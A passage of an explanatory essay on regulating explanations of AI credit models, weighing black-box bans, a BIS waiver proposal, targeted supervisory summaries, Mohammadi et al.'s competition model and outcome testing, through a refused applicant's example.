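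A ban on black boxes would not necessarily exclude this applicant, because a lender could use those four inputs, which are as easy to read as anything on a scorecard, in a readable model and keep at least part of the benefit. The loss would be greater where a black box finds patterns that nobody can turn into a curve or a paired term. On several real datasets, a black box ranked borrowers noticeably better than an ordinary scorecard, though the gap to the best readable model is often smaller.

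A ban also doesn't guarantee fairness. The readable model in Alcarva's study wasn't given applicants' sensitive characteristics, but it still approved a disadvantaged group much less often than others. The regulator would have to define "readable" too, because a scorecard with 200 inputs is simple arithmetic, yet few people could say what it does.

Applicants who know the rules may game them by changing how they look on paper without becoming safer borrowers. For example, if Ana replaced her bank debts with the unrecorded loan from her brother, the lender would estimate her risk at 12% and accept her, though her real risk might still be about 26%.

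If many applicants made their debt look low, honest applicants would suffer. Among applicants with missed payments and a short history but low debt, 12% default. Once about 21% of the group were applicants with hidden debt and a 26% default rate, the group's default rate would pass 15% (0.79 × 12 + 0.21 × 26 ≈ 15). The lender would then have to refuse everyone in the group or find a better way to measure debt.

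There is less evidence of gaming than the argument might suggest. In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) listed manipulation by consumers among the concerns in the literature, but knew of no research showing that explanations had in practice led to copied models or to attacks designed to fool a model. US lenders have had to give reasons since 1976 and still use scorecards.

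Whether applicants can exploit an explanation depends largely on the input. Ana can't hide a missed payment that her bank has reported, and if she really pays off a debt, she becomes a safer borrower, which is what the lender wants. For inputs that are easy to fake, the lender should ask for proof or stop using them. Keeping the reasons secret would also prevent honest applicants from finding errors in their records.

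Fraud checks are different because a thief can learn from each attempt and try again within minutes with another stolen card. A minimum standard that required detailed reasons for every blocked payment would help thieves more than customers.

A firm can comply with a rule on explanations and still tell the customer nothing useful. The SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) argues that the EU ruling in favour of the phone customer may achieve less than it appears to. A fixed minimum increases this risk because firms may do no more than it requires. The US rules, for example, seem to accept "length of residence" as a complete reason.

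A results test would make this harder, since the lender would have to show that readers understood the letter. But readers can also understand a letter that gives a false reason. Ana's letter, for example, clearly gave her short credit history as the reason, and most people could have repeated it afterwards. A results test is therefore safe only if someone also checks the letter against the model.

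### The BIS authors' proposal

In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that is less explainable than the rules require. They wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the BIS, which published the paper.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues begin with what they see as an irony in risk-based rules, which require the most explanation of the models that are hardest to explain. Applied strictly, these rules could exclude such models from important work without anyone deciding to ban them. The researchers worry that banks and insurers would then lose tools that manage risk or serve customers better.

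They suggest the following arrangement:

1. Firms set acceptable standards of explainability for each relevant use, with higher standards where the risk is higher.
2. Developers who choose a complex model justify it against simpler ones, across scenarios with substantially different inputs.
3. A supervisor can grant a waiver if the model falls only a little short of the standard and its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".
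4. In return, the firm adds safeguards. These could include frequent tests of whether results are stable, some of them by outsiders, closer human oversight, and "circuit breakers" that halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where the stakes are high, the firm must also be ready to stop using the model quickly.
5. For capital calculations, supervisors allow complex models only for some types of risk, or apply a stricter output floor.

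If a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard method, the ordinary output floor of 72.5% sets a minimum of $72.5 billion. That floor would not correct a model error that cuts the bank's own figure from $95 billion to $80 billion. A stricter floor of 85% would raise the figure to $85 billion, recovering a third of the error. But if a good model correctly put the total at $60 billion, the bank would still have to use $85 billion, which would give it much less reason to build a good model.

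The waiver is harder to judge because its two conditions, "limited" and "significantly better", have no numerical thresholds. If they remain undefined, each bank will negotiate their meaning with a supervisor who knows less about the model than the bank does. This would repeat the first step's problem of firms grading themselves. A supervisor could reduce the problem by requiring the bank to state the expected improvement in advance and by letting the waiver expire unless later results confirm that improvement.

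The waiver is also limited, because a supervisor can relax its own guidelines on model risk but can't excuse a lender from the laws that require it to give Ana its reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want guidelines to cover simple explanations and complaint channels for customers. The proposal makes most sense as a way to give the validator a less complete explanation in exchange for more testing.

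### What a supervisor should ask to have explained

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses an economic model to compare a ban with more selective oversight. A lender builds a credit model to make accurate predictions. The supervisor who sets the rules has a slightly different goal, such as smaller gaps between ethnic groups or better predictions in a recession.

The supervisor can't take in a model with hundreds of inputs, and sees only a short summary of it. The summary is a linear regression on a few chosen inputs, with weights set to match the model's predictions as closely as possible. The supervisor can either allow only models so simple that the summary describes them completely, or allow any model whose summary has the weights it wants.

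To solve the problem, Blattner and colleagues make some strong assumptions:

- The lender cares only about its average squared prediction error.
- The supervisor has an ideal model in mind and wants predictions close to it, also measured by squared error.
- The summary honestly describes the model in use.
- The supervisor knows as much about the data as the lender does.

Under a ban, the supervisor controls the whole model but loses every pattern that a few inputs can't express. With a summary, it controls the weights on those inputs, and the lender fills in the rest in whatever way predicts best. The comparison comes down to one condition. The supervisor should allow complex models if:

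the part of the disagreement that the summary misses < the part of the supervisor's ideal model that a simple model misses

Both sides are average squared errors. If the two parties disagree about only one or two inputs, the left side is small and a ban is wasteful.

By the same reasoning, the supervisor should ask for a summary of the inputs that best predict where it and the lender want different things. Most explanation tools instead try to describe a model's overall behaviour. In Ana's model, debt and missed payments affect the risk score most, so a general summary with two inputs would cover those. A supervisor worried about recent immigrants should ask about short credit histories instead, even though a short history alone adds only 1 point of risk.

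Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender used boosted trees with 518 inputs, while each summary used only five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying, the same cutoff Ana faced.

| Model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Squared prediction error |
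|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with no restriction | 4.55 points | 0.0934 |
| Five-input model, lender's choice | 1.79 points | 0.1103 |
| Five-input model, supervisor's choice | 1.00 point | 0.1142 |
| Boosted trees with a general summary | 0.87 points | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees with a targeted summary | 0.04 points | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary nearly eliminated the gap and increased the error by 10%. The supervisor's own choice of simple model increased the error by 22% and left a larger gap.

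In a second test, the supervisor cared only about recessions, while the lender gave them a weight of 20%. Boosted trees with a targeted summary again beat the supervisor's preferred simple model for both parties. But the lender would have done even better with a simple model of its own choosing, which had a weighted error of 0.123, compared with 0.131 for the boosted trees with the summary. Whether a lender gains from this kind of oversight therefore depends on which simple models a ban on complex models would have allowed.

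The case against a ban weakens if the assumptions change. When the lender and the supervisor disagree about many things that a few inputs can't capture, the condition above favours simple models. If the lender has data the supervisor lacks, the supervisor won't know which weights to demand. If the lender shows the supervisor one model and uses another, the summary is useless. A targeted summary also reveals only the harm it targets, so a supervisor looking for ethnic gaps could miss a penalty for older applicants.

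The test probably also overstates the loss from a ban on black boxes, because its simple models are linear regressions with five inputs, even though the ban would still allow additive models with dozens of curves.

More importantly for Ana, no applicant in this economic model receives an explanation. With five approved weights, a supervisor could be satisfied that the lender treats groups fairly, and Ana could still have no idea why she was refused. The result is a good argument against banning complex models, but not against requiring a minimum level of explanation.

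### How mandatory explanations could harm customers

Mohammadi and colleagues reach a more surprising conclusion, that forcing firms to explain everything can make both firms and customers worse off. Two firms compete in their model, and a customer's benefit from buying, apart from a fixed amount, is:

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the customer's loss from an explanation that doesn't suit them. The distance |x − e| measures how far the firm's style of explanation is from the one the customer needs, and t is how much that distance matters. The explanation level ξ runs from 0 (nothing explained) to 1 (everything explained).

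Suppose t is £40, and a customer is 0.25 away from one firm's style and 0.75 away from the other's. If neither firm explains anything, the poor fit costs her £10 at the first firm and £30 at the second, so at equal quality the first could charge her up to £20 more before she switched. At an explanation level of 0.5, the difference falls to £10. At full explanation it disappears, because both firms answer every question she has.

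The firms must then compete on price and quality alone. To avoid a price war, they offer products of different quality. In the paper's model of this kind of market, one firm cuts quality to the minimum, while the other offers a better product at twice the price. A third of customers get the worse product. Because the products are so different, neither firm has to cut its price much to keep its customers.

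The title mentions only the harm, but Mohammadi and colleagues also find that mandatory explanations often make society better off. Requiring full explanations causes harm under certain conditions. In their example of a loan model with eight inputs, a low level of explanation covers two inputs and a high level covers six. An ordinary refusal letter, which gives the principal reasons, falls somewhere in between, so the result isn't an argument against such letters.

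The model is a poor guide to refusals because it assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so nobody is turned down. It also assumes that explanations please customers but never help them correct a mistake, whereas Ana needs an explanation mainly to correct one. If correcting false records has any value, the benefit of a mandate is larger than the model implies.

The model also assumes that customers always like more explanation and choose between firms partly on that basis, but few people compare refusal letters before they apply for a loan. If customers don't choose lenders by their explanations, better explanations can't cause the change in competition that leads to the harm. The model also assumes that explanations have no effect on quality, but a lender that has to explain its refusals may find faults in its AI system, and one that has to simplify its system may lose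 accuracy.

Mohammadi and colleagues examine the alternative of letting firms decide whether to explain. When customers differ mainly in the explanations they want, at most one of the two firms chooses to explain anything. That might be acceptable for film recommendations, but in lending, whether Ana got a reason would depend on where she had applied.

Their work does expose a weakness in the argument from equal treatment. They prove that even a mandate can't guarantee different groups benefit equally from explanations, because the same level of explanation can suit one group's needs better than another's. A lender that sends everyone the same letter still has to test it on different kinds of readers.

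### Substitutes for explanation

Some people would rather judge a model by its results than ask for explanations of its decisions. Four methods are common, and each catches problems that explanations can miss.

| Substitute | What it can catch | What it can't give Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | A group refused too often, or wrong estimates of risk | The reasons for her own refusal |
| Appeal | A mistake she can identify | A way to know which fact to dispute |
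| Output limits | Losses or errors beyond a set size | Help with a wrong refusal inside the limit |
| Monitoring | A sudden change in the model's behaviour | Help with a fault that was there from the start |

Outcome testing is the most valuable of these. Better Markets cites the student lender Earnest Operations, which paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. Its model had used the default rates of applicants' colleges, which penalised graduates of historically Black colleges, including some with strong credit scores. A single applicant could have learned from an accurate letter that their college's default rate counted against them, but couldn't have seen the wider pattern, so explanations can't replace outcome testing either.

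Judging lenders by results also has problems. Blattner and colleagues point out that the results arrive late, and that a regulator who sees heavy losses can't easily tell whether the lender decided badly or was unlucky. Lenders who expect to be punished for both may become too cautious and refuse more applicants.

Refused applicants also have no repayment record to check the model's predictions against. A lender could fix this by approving a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Out of 200 people like Ana, about 52 would default if the model's 26% estimate were right, and about 28 if their real risk were 14%. That difference is large enough to show which figure is right. But the experiment would lead to dozens of defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender, and it still wouldn't show whether Ana's own record was correct.

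An appeal addresses a refused applicant's own case, but without reasons she has to guess what to contest. If she was refused because of missed payments, she might spend weeks gathering proof of a longer credit history, which wouldn't reverse the decision. Better Markets wants lenders to keep the inputs, model versions and records needed to reconstruct any decision. A lender that can do that can also rerun the decision without the missed payments, see that she would have been approved, and cite the missed payments in its refusal letter. A good appeals process therefore already includes most of what a lender needs to explain a refusal.

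Output limits and monitoring protect the firm more than the applicant. A lender might set its system to stop automatically if it refuses more than 40% of applicants in a day. If the system normally refuses 25%, it could wrongly refuse an applicant on an ordinary day without reaching the limit.

### A floor with scaling above it

The best approach is to set a fixed minimum level of explanation for people who are turned down and flexible requirements for everyone else. The table compares this approach with entirely fixed and entirely flexible standards for three decisions.

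| Approach | Ana's refusal | A card payment she can release by text | A capital model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 for everything | Reasons she can contest | More detail than she needs, and perhaps useful to a thief | Too little for the validator |
| A ban on black boxes | A readable model, but possibly still a vague letter | Possibly worse fraud detection | Easier validation, with some loss of accuracy |
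| A results test alone | A clear letter that might be false | Little to test | Few readers to test it on |
| Scaling alone | Whatever the lender thinks her loss deserves | Level 1 | Level 4 |
| A floor with scaling | Specific, true reasons, however the lender rates her loss | Level 1 | Level 4 |

For the floor to work, the law has to list the decisions it covers, such as refusals of credit, insurance and bank accounts. If it covered only "high-stakes" decisions, firms would again be rating the stakes of their own decisions. The floor could also cover blocked payments and accounts after a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, unless the law forbids the bank to disclose its reasons. Any such cut-off is arbitrary, but Ana can check whether it has passed, which she can't do with a bank's internal rating of her inconvenience.

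The minimum standard should require specific reasons that accurately reflect how the model reached its decision, the source of any record that counted against the applicant, and a way to contest it. It shouldn't prescribe a technique such as SHAP, because a method that works for one model can mislead for another. FinRegLab (2026) advises lenders to validate each explanation technique in the context where they use it.

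Above the minimum requirement, the French scale or a similar one can determine what explanation validators, boards and auditors need, and supervisors can consider waivers like those Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose.

This arrangement bans some models from some uses. If a lender can't establish the true reasons for a language model's refusals, it can't let that model refuse applicants, however accurate the model's predictions are. It could still use the same model to sort documents or to help staff search the lending policy. The restriction ends once someone finds a reliable way to establish the reasons for the model's refusals.

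The floor would also have to cover offers on materially worse terms, as well as refusals. If only refusals required a full explanation, a lender could avoid giving Ana one by offering her the loan at a very high interest rate. Covering such offers would give borrowers protection closer to what US insurance customers already have.
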